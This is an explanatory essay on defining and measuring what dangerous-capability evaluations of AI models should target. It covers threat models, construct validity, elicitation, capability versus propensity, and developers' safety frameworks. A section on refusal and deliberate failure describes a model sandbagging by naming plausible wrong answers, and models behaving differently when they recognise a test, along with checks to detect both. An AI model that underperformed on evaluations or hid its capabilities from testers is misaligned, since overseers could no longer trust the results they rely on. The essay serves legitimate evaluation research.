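# Choosing and defining what dangerous-capability evaluations should measure

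## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and why their targets need defining

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a general-purpose AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. In this field, a capability is what a model can do under stated conditions when testers try to bring it out. Evaluators distinguish it from propensity, which is what the model tends to do. In an early statement of the idea, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wrote that developers should find out whether a model has skills such as offensive hacking or strong manipulation, and separately whether it is inclined to use them for harm. A more recent list, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, includes cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI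 research and development, and unconstrained autonomy.

Some tests take much more time and effort than others. A computer can quickly mark a set of exam-style questions. In "capture the flag" cybersecurity exercises, the model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a practice system. In an uplift study, researchers compare how people do on a task with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of current practice, reports that automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture, while studies with people take longer and provide evidence closer to the real risk.

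Developers run most of these tests on their own models. The British and American government institutes also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, as the funder Open Philanthropy noted in a 2025 call for proposals. Developers bring in outside evaluators too. These evaluators often get limited access to the model and little time with it, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

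Companies and governments rely in part on the results of dangerous-capability evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A worrying result can lead a developer to add safeguards, hold back a release or stop training, and several companies have published capability thresholds that specify in advance which results should have that effect. Article 51 of the EU AI Act also lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers it an open question how far anyone can rely on capability assessments for such decisions.

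### From a feared outcome to a decision

An invented case shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help someone start an epidemic. Virologists on its staff write a quiz of 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and the model gets 80 right. Whether 80% is alarming depends on a chain of reasoning that began well before the quiz and continues after it:

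feared outcome → threat model → construct → task set → score → claim → decision

The feared outcome is an epidemic. The threat model describes an actor, a harmful outcome and the steps between them. Here the actor might be a person with some undergraduate biology and no laboratory experience who wants to produce a virus. The construct is an attribute that evaluators can't observe directly and must infer from results. The staff picked "expert knowledge of virology" because they think the lack of it is what currently stops such a person. The 100 questions are the task set and 80% is the score. Someone draws a claim from the score ("the model has expert knowledge of virology"), and the claim supports a decision, perhaps to delay the release.

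Each arrow is an inference that can fail. The threat model, for example, can miss a route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators would have to find every route a malicious actor could find, and that the problem is worse for AI systems acting on their own, which may notice routes that humans overlook. The developer in the example considered a lone novice but not a trained virologist hoping to save six months, and textbook questions reveal little about what the model could do for the virologist.

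An evaluation can measure the wrong construct even when the threat model is sound. If laboratory work, rather than a lack of knowledge, is what stops novices, a test of a model's knowledge would miss the bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives another example, in which a model fails a test of devising novel biological threats but may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

Next, the tasks have to represent the real activity. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes this step explicit for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Where a developer replaces the claim "the model is poor at discovering vulnerabilities" with "the model failed this set of vulnerability-discovery tasks", the template adds a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent real-world scenarios. If the side-claim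 is false, the argument fails, however carefully the testers recorded the model's failures.

The score can also misstate how well the model can do the tasks. It may be too low because the testers wrote poor prompts, because the model refused to answer, or because it deliberately underperformed. It may be too high because the questions were in its training data. Making a decision from the score requires a threshold, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators set it while designing the test and explain why that level of capability makes the threat more likely. A common threshold is the performance of human experts, which assumes, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, that risk becomes unacceptable only once capabilities approach expert level.

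If each of the six arrows had a 90% chance of holding, and the chances were independent (they probably aren't), the whole chain would have only about a 53% chance of holding. The number is illustrative, but it is a reason to write the inferences down. Barnett and Thiergart go further and want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. The halt is a very demanding proposal, because they also think that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, but the case for publishing the list doesn't depend on it.

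The inference also depends on whether the evaluator wants to reassure or to warn. A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test must also fail at the dangerous act, while a high score justifies a warning only if success on the test is sufficient, or nearly so, for the act. The virology quiz seems better suited to reassurance. It is hard to see how a model that, properly prompted, does no better than guessing on basic virology could coach a novice through the subject, but a model that gets 80% could still be useless to somebody whose cells keep dying. Open Philanthropy had this gap in mind when it asked for evaluations that can "rule in" a risk, where a strong result would itself be compelling evidence of the capability to cause serious harm.

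### What the 80% supports

In Salaudeen and colleagues' vocabulary, a claim is any assertion or decision about a system that someone bases on its evaluation results. A claim can be about a criterion, which is directly observable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. When evaluators take an observable result as evidence about a construct, the result is an indicator of it. The same quiz score can be a criterion in one argument and an indicator in another. The further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the stronger the evidence it needs.

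Salaudeen and colleagues examine a series of claims that people make from scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first is that a model "can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry", and the last is that it has general reasoning ability. Claims based on scores from the virology quiz can be examined in the same way.

| Claim drawn from the 80% | What the claim is about | Extra premise it needs |
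|---|---|---|
| The model answers similar questions correctly about 80% of the time | The criterion that the quiz measures | The 100 questions fairly sample the larger pool, and the model did not meet them in training |
| The model answers virology questions that researchers put in their own words | A different criterion | Accuracy with four options on the page predicts accuracy without them |
| The model has expert knowledge of virology | A construct | The questions cover what experts know, experts score no better than about 80%, and nothing except knowledge explains the model's score |
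| The model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed | A construct | Knowing the facts goes together with diagnosing faults from an incomplete description |
| Novices with the model complete a harmless laboratory exercise more often than novices with internet search | A criterion that researchers can observe in a trial | Novices know what to ask, notice wrong answers and can act on right ones, and search would have served them less well |
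| The model lets a novice produce a virus | A construct, the ability to help a novice produce a pathogen | The harmless exercise resembles the real project, and materials, equipment and time would not have stopped the novice anyway |

Even the most modest of these claims is somewhat uncertain. With 100 questions, sampling error alone means the model's long-run accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 72% to 88%. More multiple-choice questions would narrow that range, but they wouldn't help support the claims about novices, which need a different kind of evidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes a model that emits dangerous content from one that meaningfully increases the harmful actions its users can perform.

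People often skip steps in this reasoning without noticing. The *Singapore Consensus* reports a finding that leading models surpass PhD-level experts "in their ability to assist in developing virology lab protocols". An "ability to assist" is already a construct inferred from test results. A reader who concludes from it that amateurs can now make viruses is also assuming several premises from the bottom of the table.

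A test can be useful for predicting a criterion even when nobody agrees on what construct it measures, a point that Salaudeen and colleagues take from the testing theorists Lissitz and Samuelsen. If trials with many different models had found that quiz scores track how well novices do in the laboratory exercise, the developer could use the quiz as a predictor without settling what "expert knowledge of virology" means. But such trials are slow and expensive. Without them, the developer has to define expert knowledge of virology in order to argue that the quiz measures it and that it predicts how well novices do in the exercise.

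### Two ways to miss the construct

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick describes two major threats to any test of a construct and thinks that both are present in every assessment. One, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test omits an important part of what it is meant to measure. A virology quiz meant to measure "expert knowledge" has this fault when it includes many questions on how viruses replicate and none on keeping a cell culture alive, at least if expert knowledge includes what experts know how to do.

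Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. Messick separates irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. The quiz would be irrelevantly easy if the correct option were usually the longest one, since a model could gain marks without knowing any virology. Questions that relied on photographs the model could not open would add irrelevant difficulty. In a test of danger, irrelevant difficulty is probably the more serious problem, because it makes a capable model look safe.

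What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading. The reading is a contaminant if the score is supposed to reflect knowledge, but a legitimate part of the test if the score is supposed to predict performance in a job that also requires reading. Similarly, suppose the model declined ten of the virology questions as too dangerous and the marking scheme counted them as wrong. Those refusals distort the score as a measure of what the model can do, but they should count if the claim is about what an ordinary user gets from the released product. The developer therefore needs to decide what the quiz is for before deciding how to mark it.

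### From a loose idea to a definition

Political scientists, who have to measure things like democracy, treat that decision as a separate step. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish the background concept, the range of meanings people attach to a term, from the systematised concept, the explicit definition a researcher adopts. The measuring instrument and the scores come only after that definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt the scheme to generative AI. In their version, the systematised concept has to specify what observable things the concept causes or consists in, which indicators capture them, and how to combine those indicators into a measurement.

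In the example, "expert knowledge of virology" is still a background concept. One member of staff takes it to mean knowing the research literature, while another takes it to mean being the person colleagues call when an experiment fails. A systematised version might be the ability to identify why a standard virology procedure failed, from a written description and a photograph, as often as a working virologist does. The indicator is then the proportion of failures that the model diagnoses correctly. The instrument is everything the testers build to measure that proportion, including the cases, prompts, answer key and marking rule. Under this definition, the original quiz looks like the wrong instrument, and the testers can see that without running it.

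Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often skip the middle step and go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. Their example is mathematical reasoning. People cite both MATH and FrontierMath as measures of it, but MATH's creators had "problem-solving abilities" in mind, while FrontierMath's were thinking of AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that more than half rested on a contested definition or on none, according to Branford and Kraft's *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). The review covered language-model benchmarks in general, so the rate for dangerous-capability tests may differ. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a similar habit among safety benchmarks, whose scores can depend on chains of proxies that their creators assume are valid without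 justification.

An explicit definition lets subject experts correct a test before anyone has paid for it. Evaluators who understand language models seldom understand virology or the habits of would-be attackers, and the people who do understand those things can't easily criticise a marking script, but they can criticise a one-sentence definition. A virologist who reads the definition above might object that photographs are the easy part, or that novices fail long before they have a procedure to troubleshoot, and either objection would change the test.

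Salaudeen and colleagues disagree with Wallach and colleagues about where to start. Wallach and colleagues define the concept first, then build an instrument to measure it. Salaudeen and colleagues allow evaluators to start with existing, imperfect scores and work out which narrower claims those scores support, since nobody can build a new test for every claim. This is tempting for a developer with a release date and many old benchmarks, and it is legitimate as long as the developer really does narrow the claim. That is hard with dangerous capabilities, because the developer still has to decide whether the model could help a novice cause an epidemic, even if the only available score comes from a quiz.

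An evaluator who wants to start from the danger therefore needs a way to choose which of a model's possible capabilities to define and test, and must be able to justify that choice to someone who would have picked a different target.

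## What it means to say that a model has a capability

Suppose the developer in the virology example adopts the sharper definition, and its testers show the model 100 written descriptions of failed laboratory procedures, each with a photograph. The model identifies the fault in 60 of them. A colleague then adds an instruction to decline questions about viruses, and the model identifies none, although it is no worse at explaining failed experiments than it was before.

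To describe what happened, evaluators have to distinguish capability from performance, propensity and knowledge. Performance is what a system did on particular tasks on a particular occasion, and here it fell sharply. Propensity is what the system tends to do, which the instruction also changed. Knowledge is the information a system can draw on. A model may have every relevant fact about a dead cell culture and still fail to combine them into a diagnosis. With a search tool, a model may reach the diagnosis using facts it never learned.

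The capability is the best performance that someone could get from the system by permitted means. To put it more exactly, let S be the system, X a family of tasks, and E the set of elicitation methods that the evaluator allows. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out the best performance. Then:

capability of S at X, given E = the highest probability of success at a task from X that any method in E achieves

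A single test estimates the probability of success with a single method. If testers get a 60% success rate, they have evidence that the capability is at least about 60%, but a better prompt might get 75%. Successes are therefore enough to support a warning, but an evaluator who wants to reassure people has to argue that the testers tried hard enough.

But under this formula, any model that can copy text will score 100% if E includes a prompt that contains the answer key. The formula also doesn't specify what a probability of success implies about untested tasks. Researchers have proposed several accounts of capability that are relevant to these problems.

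### Three accounts of capability

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats a capability as a latent property, a construct that explains a pattern of successes and failures. In his example of a system that navigates mazes, a performance-oriented evaluator reports the percentage of mazes solved, while a capability-oriented one might report the largest maze the system solves reliably. Using easier mazes raises the percentage but should not change the reported capability.

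Saying that a model has a capability may treat an abstraction as a thing, a mistake philosophers call reification. Burden replies that science depends on such constructs, including gravity, and that they are legitimate when people agree on what they mean and have evidence that the tests measure them. But evidence that a test measures a construct in humans may not apply to AI systems. For example, a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test partly because it can't read, so the score wouldn't be a good measure of its intelligence.

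*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability more cautiously, as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, without assuming a hidden property behind it. One failed item is only an observation, since the wording may have been ambiguous or the marking script may have misread the answer. This rule is sensible for interpreting results, but it offers little help with untested conditions, which are often the ones that matter in this field.

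Those untested conditions are central to *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026), which treats capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. The glass is fragile even on the shelf, because it would break if hit hard enough. Engineers measure fragility by varying the force and recording when things break. Evaluators would similarly keep the system fixed, vary the demands of the task, and record how the probability of success changes. For cyberattacks, the demands might include the number of steps in the attack, the novelty of the vulnerability and the specialist knowledge required.

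In the virology example, the testers might vary the number of faults in a procedure and how much the description leaves out. The model might diagnose nearly all the cases with a single fault and almost none with several. The average of 60% would not show this, and it would change with the mix of cases. Voudouris and colleagues compare such averages to dipping eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, into a cup of tea and reporting its temperature as 62.5% because five of them reacted.

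Voudouris and colleagues also object to inferring the difficulty of tasks and the ability of systems from the same table of scores, because "difficult" then means only "what these systems fail". Evaluators should define each task's demands beforehand, independently of the scores. If harmless and dangerous tasks share the same demands, evaluators could measure success on the harmless ones and extrapolate, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without destroying it. This would be very useful for tests that nobody can ethically run. It is mostly a hope at present, because researchers don't yet know which features of a task make it hard for a language model, as Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge.

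The conditional account starts from the old idea that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Burden credits the account to Harding and Sharadin and considers it broadly similar to his own view. Since it is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything, the account uses a weaker notion of trying. A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. The model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of tasks whenever it tries in this sense.

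Testers can close the loophole in the formula by changing the input to check whether the model is trying. Its diagnosis should change if they alter the incubator temperature in a case so that the true fault is different, but not if they only reword the description. A model that copies from an answer key in the prompt fails this check, because its answer follows the key even when the true fault changes.

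The conditional account also changes how testers calculate a success rate. Suppose the model declines 40 of 100 cases, attempts the other 60 and gets 54 right. It has succeeded in 54% of all cases and 90% of its attempts, and the 90% is the relevant figure under this account. That figure could still mislead if the model attempted only the easy cases, so testers should report how many cases they excluded and what those cases were like.

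The three accounts are largely compatible. Someone could believe that a latent property explains a model's successes, measure it by varying task demands, and leave out the cases the model didn't attempt. The accounts lead to different conclusions mainly when a model behaves strangely.

### Why evaluators should state their account

A score supports a claim about capability only if the evaluator assumes something about how capability produces scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that most evaluators make this assumption without saying so. Averaging the marks, for example, treats each question as equally informative and each error as random noise that cancels out:

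observed score = capability + random error

Jo and Wilson think this fits language models badly. A model's errors shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the earlier conversation, so the equation needs a separate term for each. Most benchmarks phrase each question only one way, and the same small team usually writes all the questions, so averaging can't separate the model's capability from its reaction to that team's style.

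To show that the choice of theory matters, researchers ran seven open models on eight tasks with many rewordings and analysed the answers in four ways. Simple averages and a method that adjusts for question difficulty mostly ranked the models in the same order. But when one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks, the second method gave it a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. The other two methods estimated separate skills. One treated failures at recommending films as evidence of weak social reasoning. The other also accounted for a lack of world knowledge, and gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning.

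So the same answers supported different claims about what the models lacked. The models were small and the tasks harmless. The agreement on rankings suggests that the choice of theory matters less for ranking models than for explaining what they can do. A developer needs that explanation to decide whether its model could coach a novice.

### Naming the system and the elicitation

Each account of capability must specify what it means by "the model", which can be the trained network alone, the network with its instructions and filters, or a whole product with search and other tools. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass is still fragile in a padded box. Dropping the box tests the glass and the box together. They make a related objection to studies in which people use a model to attempt something dangerous, since the result depends heavily on who the people are.

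The right subject depends on the question that the developer wants to answer:

| System tested | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Network with its refusals trained away and no filters | What could someone do with stolen or published weights? |
| Released product with all safeguards on | What does an ordinary customer get? |
| Released product, with testers trying to get around the safeguards | What could a persistent customer get? |
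| Network with tools and a scaffold, meaning software that lets it work in many steps and keep notes | What could it do as an agent, or for a well-equipped user? |

The elicitation belongs in the definition for the same reason. An hour of prompting by one employee and a month of work by a specialist team are different values of E, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same network. The claim must also include a budget, because a model might solve a problem with a day of computation that it can't solve in a minute.

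A complete claim about the virology model might read: "With its refusals trained away, and given web search, expert prompting and one attempt per case, the model identifies the fault in at least 60% of cases from this family." This is clumsy, but a reader can see what would make it false, whereas almost any result could be consistent with "the model can troubleshoot virology."

### Refusal, fine-tuning and deliberate failure

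All three accounts can explain a model's refusals fairly easily, as long as some other prompt gets an answer. On the latent account, the refusals distort the score. On the dispositional account, they reflect something other than the demands of the task, and on the conditional account, they don't count as attempts. All three therefore imply that the model kept its capability when the developer's colleague added the instruction.

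A model that refused every possible prompt would be a harder case for the conditional account. It might be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though nobody could prompt it to try. Calling this a capability seems odd if people can reach the model only through a company's servers, but natural if criminals have the weights and can train the refusals away. Specifying E resolves this, because the capability is zero if E contains only prompts and may be high if E includes further training.

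Further training, or fine-tuning, can bring out a capability the model already had or teach it a new one. If 50 examples of ordinary question answering raise a model's score on virology cases from 0% to 60%, it almost certainly had the capability already. If the same gain takes 20,000 cases with expert diagnoses, the training probably created much of the capability. Testers can get some evidence of which happened by giving a weaker model the same training. If that model also reaches 60%, the examples probably taught the capability. The fine-tuned network is strictly a new system, but if the actor in the threat model could do the same training, the developer should count the result wherever the capability came from.

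Deliberate underperformance causes more trouble. A model could work out the true fault in each case and then name a plausible wrong one. Its answer would change when testers changed the fault and stay the same when they only reworded the case, so it would pass the behavioural check for trying. But every answer would be wrong, and testers would record the model as incapable. The conditional account's definition may still be right, since the best explanation of these answers is that the model is avoiding success, but testers would need other evidence to discover this.

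To check for deliberate underperformance, the dispositional account suggests holding the difficulty constant and varying the incentives. For instance, testers can tell the model in some runs that a high score will lead to restrictions and in others that it will lead to release. If accuracy falls only when success appears to be penalized, lack of capability is a poor explanation. Failing easy cases while passing hard ones is also suspicious. Neither check would catch a model that consistently imitated a weaker one, which is a reason to include fine-tuning on correct answers in E.

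Many copies of a model working together may also succeed at a task that each copy would fail alone. Suppose a project involves more material than one copy can keep track of, but 30 copies can divide it up and check each other's work. The capability then belongs to the group and the software that coordinates it, so testing one copy, even a thousand times, would not reveal it. If the actor in the threat model could afford to run 30 copies, the evaluator should test the group as one system.

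### One success in many attempts

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed compute budget. A task counts as practically impossible for the model if that probability is below a tiny threshold, and as reliably solvable if it is above a higher one. The higher threshold keeps lucky guesses from counting as capability, which makes sense for researchers studying how models learn to reason, but an attacker may need the model to succeed only once.

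If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of success, and fifty give about 92%. A developer who reported only the single-attempt rate would understate how likely a user is to succeed with repeated attempts.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. A 5% average could also come from a model that always solves one task in 20 and never solves the other 19. Fifty attempts at a randomly chosen task would then produce at least one success only 5% of the time. Testers can distinguish the two cases by repeating each task many times and reporting the results for each task.

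The 92% also doesn't help someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. A person trying to break into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt worked. A novice with 50 different explanations for a dead cell culture can't tell which is right, and one chosen at random has a 5% chance of being correct. Testing them all in the laboratory would work eventually, but it would take weeks of labour and a lot of cells.

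When a test for correct answers is imperfect, most of the answers it accepts can still be wrong. Suppose the novice has a test that accepts every correct explanation but also accepts 10% of the wrong ones. On average, the 50 explanations include 2.5 correct ones and 47.5 wrong ones, and the test accepts 4.75 of the wrong ones. An accepted explanation is therefore correct only about a third of the time. The novice would need a better test to raise that proportion, because generating 500 explanations instead of 50 wouldn't change it. Evaluators who allow many attempts should therefore say who or what recognises success, and whether a failed attempt costs money or alerts a defender.

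### Capability and propensity together

Voudouris and colleagues treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions. A model's capabilities show in how its behaviour varies with the demands of a task, while its propensities show in how its behaviour varies with incentives, such as whether the user gives a benevolent reason for a harmful request or whether anyone seems to be watching. The two are conceptually independent, so a model may be highly capable of writing malware but very unlikely to do it.

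In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the distinction rests on a different feature. More of a capability always helps, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. Their example offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so success requires a level of risk aversion inside what they call an ideal band. In simplified form:

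P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and A scales the peak to 1. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If u is infinite, no amount of the propensity is too much, and the formula becomes a standard formula for capability.

That limiting case creates a difficulty for dangerous-capability work. For someone who wants help making a weapon, a more willing model is always better, so willingness would look like a capability by the shape of the curve. Separating demands from incentives seems more useful here because it distinguishes what a model could do from what it would do, even when more of both makes harm more likely.

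Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in 12 models: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and willingness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. For each propensity, they wrote roughly 250 questions easy enough that a lack of capability would rarely explain a failure. They used instructions of varying strength to push the models in either direction. The measured propensity usually matched the instructions closely, though one model's introversion hardly changed.

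They then asked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. On six existing tests not designed around these propensities, they added all but the preference for red or blue to 18 capability measures. Adding these three propensities improved prediction of results on an unseen test by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the predictor had already seen other questions from the same tests, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. These effects are small, and introversion is very different from a tendency to sabotage. But the study shows that researchers can estimate a propensity on one set of tasks and use it to predict behaviour on another.

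How much propensity matters to a risk depends on whether the harmful intent comes from the user or the model, and on who controls the safeguards. If a malicious user has the weights and can remove the refusals, the model's original tendency to refuse offers little protection, and capability is the main thing to measure. If the user has to go through a company's service, both capability and propensity matter. For example, if the model complies with 2% of dangerous requests and answers correctly 60% of the time when it does, each request has a 1.2% chance of success. Fifty independent requests have about a 45% chance of producing at least one correct answer, though the user must be able to recognise it.

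A model will cause harm on its own initiative only if it has both the capability and a propensity to use it. Strong evidence that it lacks the capability would therefore be enough to rule this risk out. Evidence that it lacks the propensity is harder to rely on, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one.

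## What makes a capability dangerous

An evaluator could define and measure a model's ability to forge wills as carefully as its ability to diagnose failed virology procedures, so a good definition doesn't settle which capability to test. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running outside its developer's control. They described each one briefly and had very severe harms in mind, but gave no explicit rule for deciding what belonged on the list. Developers have since published such rules.

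### Selection rules in the current frameworks

The most explicit rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category", which it measures for each major deployment, if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
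- Severe: the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) would not allow the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or by that actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Measurability differs from the other criteria because a capability can be extremely dangerous and still be hard to measure. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities off its tracked list. It explained that much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. These capabilities became a "Research Category", for which OpenAI develops threat models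 and tests but has no capability thresholds yet. This is a reasonable way to allocate effort, since a company can't act on the results of a test it can't build. But a capability's absence from the tracked list is not evidence that it is safe.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to do so. Suppose a path requires finding a flaw in a company's software, writing code to exploit it, and going unnoticed in the company's network. A model that can do only the first two falls short of the minimal set. But a criminal who is already good at going unnoticed could supply the missing skill, so the minimal set depends on what the people using the model can already do. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability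 levels" for significant risks that could arise below the critical levels.

Anthropic's approach has changed more than the others. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy paired capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and rules for publishing Risk Reports and having outsiders review them.

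Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) begin by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The list always includes four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the developer then estimates how likely and severe each risk is, and adds safeguards until it judges every risk acceptable.

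| Framework | Test for inclusion | Who decides | What is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable | An internal Safety Advisory Group approves threat models and advises; company leaders decide; a board committee oversees them | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | A foreseeable path to severe harm, and the minimal capabilities for following it | The company, which consults outside experts where it sees a need | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment |
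| Anthropic | At first, a level of capability that makes catastrophic risk unacceptable without added safeguards; since 2026, Risk Reports have a central role | The company; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports | Catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research |
| European Commission | A risk of one of the broad types that could stem from the model; the four named risks need no further argument | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies |

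In every row, the developer applies the test to its own model. Each new category requires more tests and may delay a release, so developers have a reason to keep their lists short. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the 2026 update but criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same criticism seems to apply, to different degrees, to the other developers.

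OpenAI's rule for selecting capabilities may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. In late September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Both statements concern safeguards more than selection, and OpenAI used the existing framework to classify its Astra model on 1 September, so the five criteria from April 2025 appear to remain in force.

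### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked category in OpenAI's framework until April 2025. OpenAI said it removed the category because many of the problems require society-wide solutions and the risks don't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It now deals with persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the new framework, though some praised its clearer risk categories.

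The need for society-wide solutions is a weak reason to take a capability off a list of dangers. It concerns who should deal with the danger, and a danger that no company can handle alone may be worse for that reason. Severity is a relevant consideration, but how much harm persuasion could cause depends on how persuasive one imagines the model to be. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to the removal of persuasion and quotes the old version's highest level, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could presumably cause severe harm. OpenAI's argument about severity is more convincing for a model that writes slightly better campaign leaflets.

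Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework*, 2025).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation, which the company's Preparedness Framework leaves out. The new framework also has a lower severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework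 "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Whether a capability counts as dangerous can therefore depend on the severity threshold and the law as well as on what the model can do.

### From a threat model to five premises

All these rules require a threat model, which is an account of how a capability would lead to harm. An evaluator starts with the harmful outcome and works backwards through the steps needed to reach it. At each step, the evaluator asks what the actor needs, what the actor already has, and where the attempt would probably fail. OpenAI, for example, divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A person with an undergraduate degree and a trained virologist would probably get stuck at different stages, so the evaluator ends up with a different threat model for each.

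Once the evaluator has found the place where an actor gets stuck, the argument for calling a capability dangerous has five premises:

1. The outcome is severe.
2. There is a credible path to it.
3. A step on that path is a bottleneck for a given actor.
4. The model relaxes the bottleneck.
5. The remaining bottlenecks don't cancel the effect.

If all five premises hold, the model makes a severe outcome more likely, which is a reasonable definition of "dangerous". OpenAI's criteria of severity and plausibility roughly match the first two premises, and "net new" covers much of the next two. None of its criteria directly addresses the remaining bottlenecks, although OpenAI relied on them when it cited the difficulty of getting fissile material.

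**The outcome is severe.** Any threshold for severity is partly arbitrary, and a high one tends to exclude harm that accumulates in small amounts. If a model helped swindlers take $10,000 each from 30 million people, the $300 billion loss would meet OpenAI's financial threshold. But fraud might still fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because banks and police could respond while it was going on. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms, and that a high threshold ensures the worst risks get enough attention. This justifies a short list of dangerous capabilities but not calling everything else safe, so an evaluator who reports that a model isn't dangerous should say how much harm would have counted as severe.

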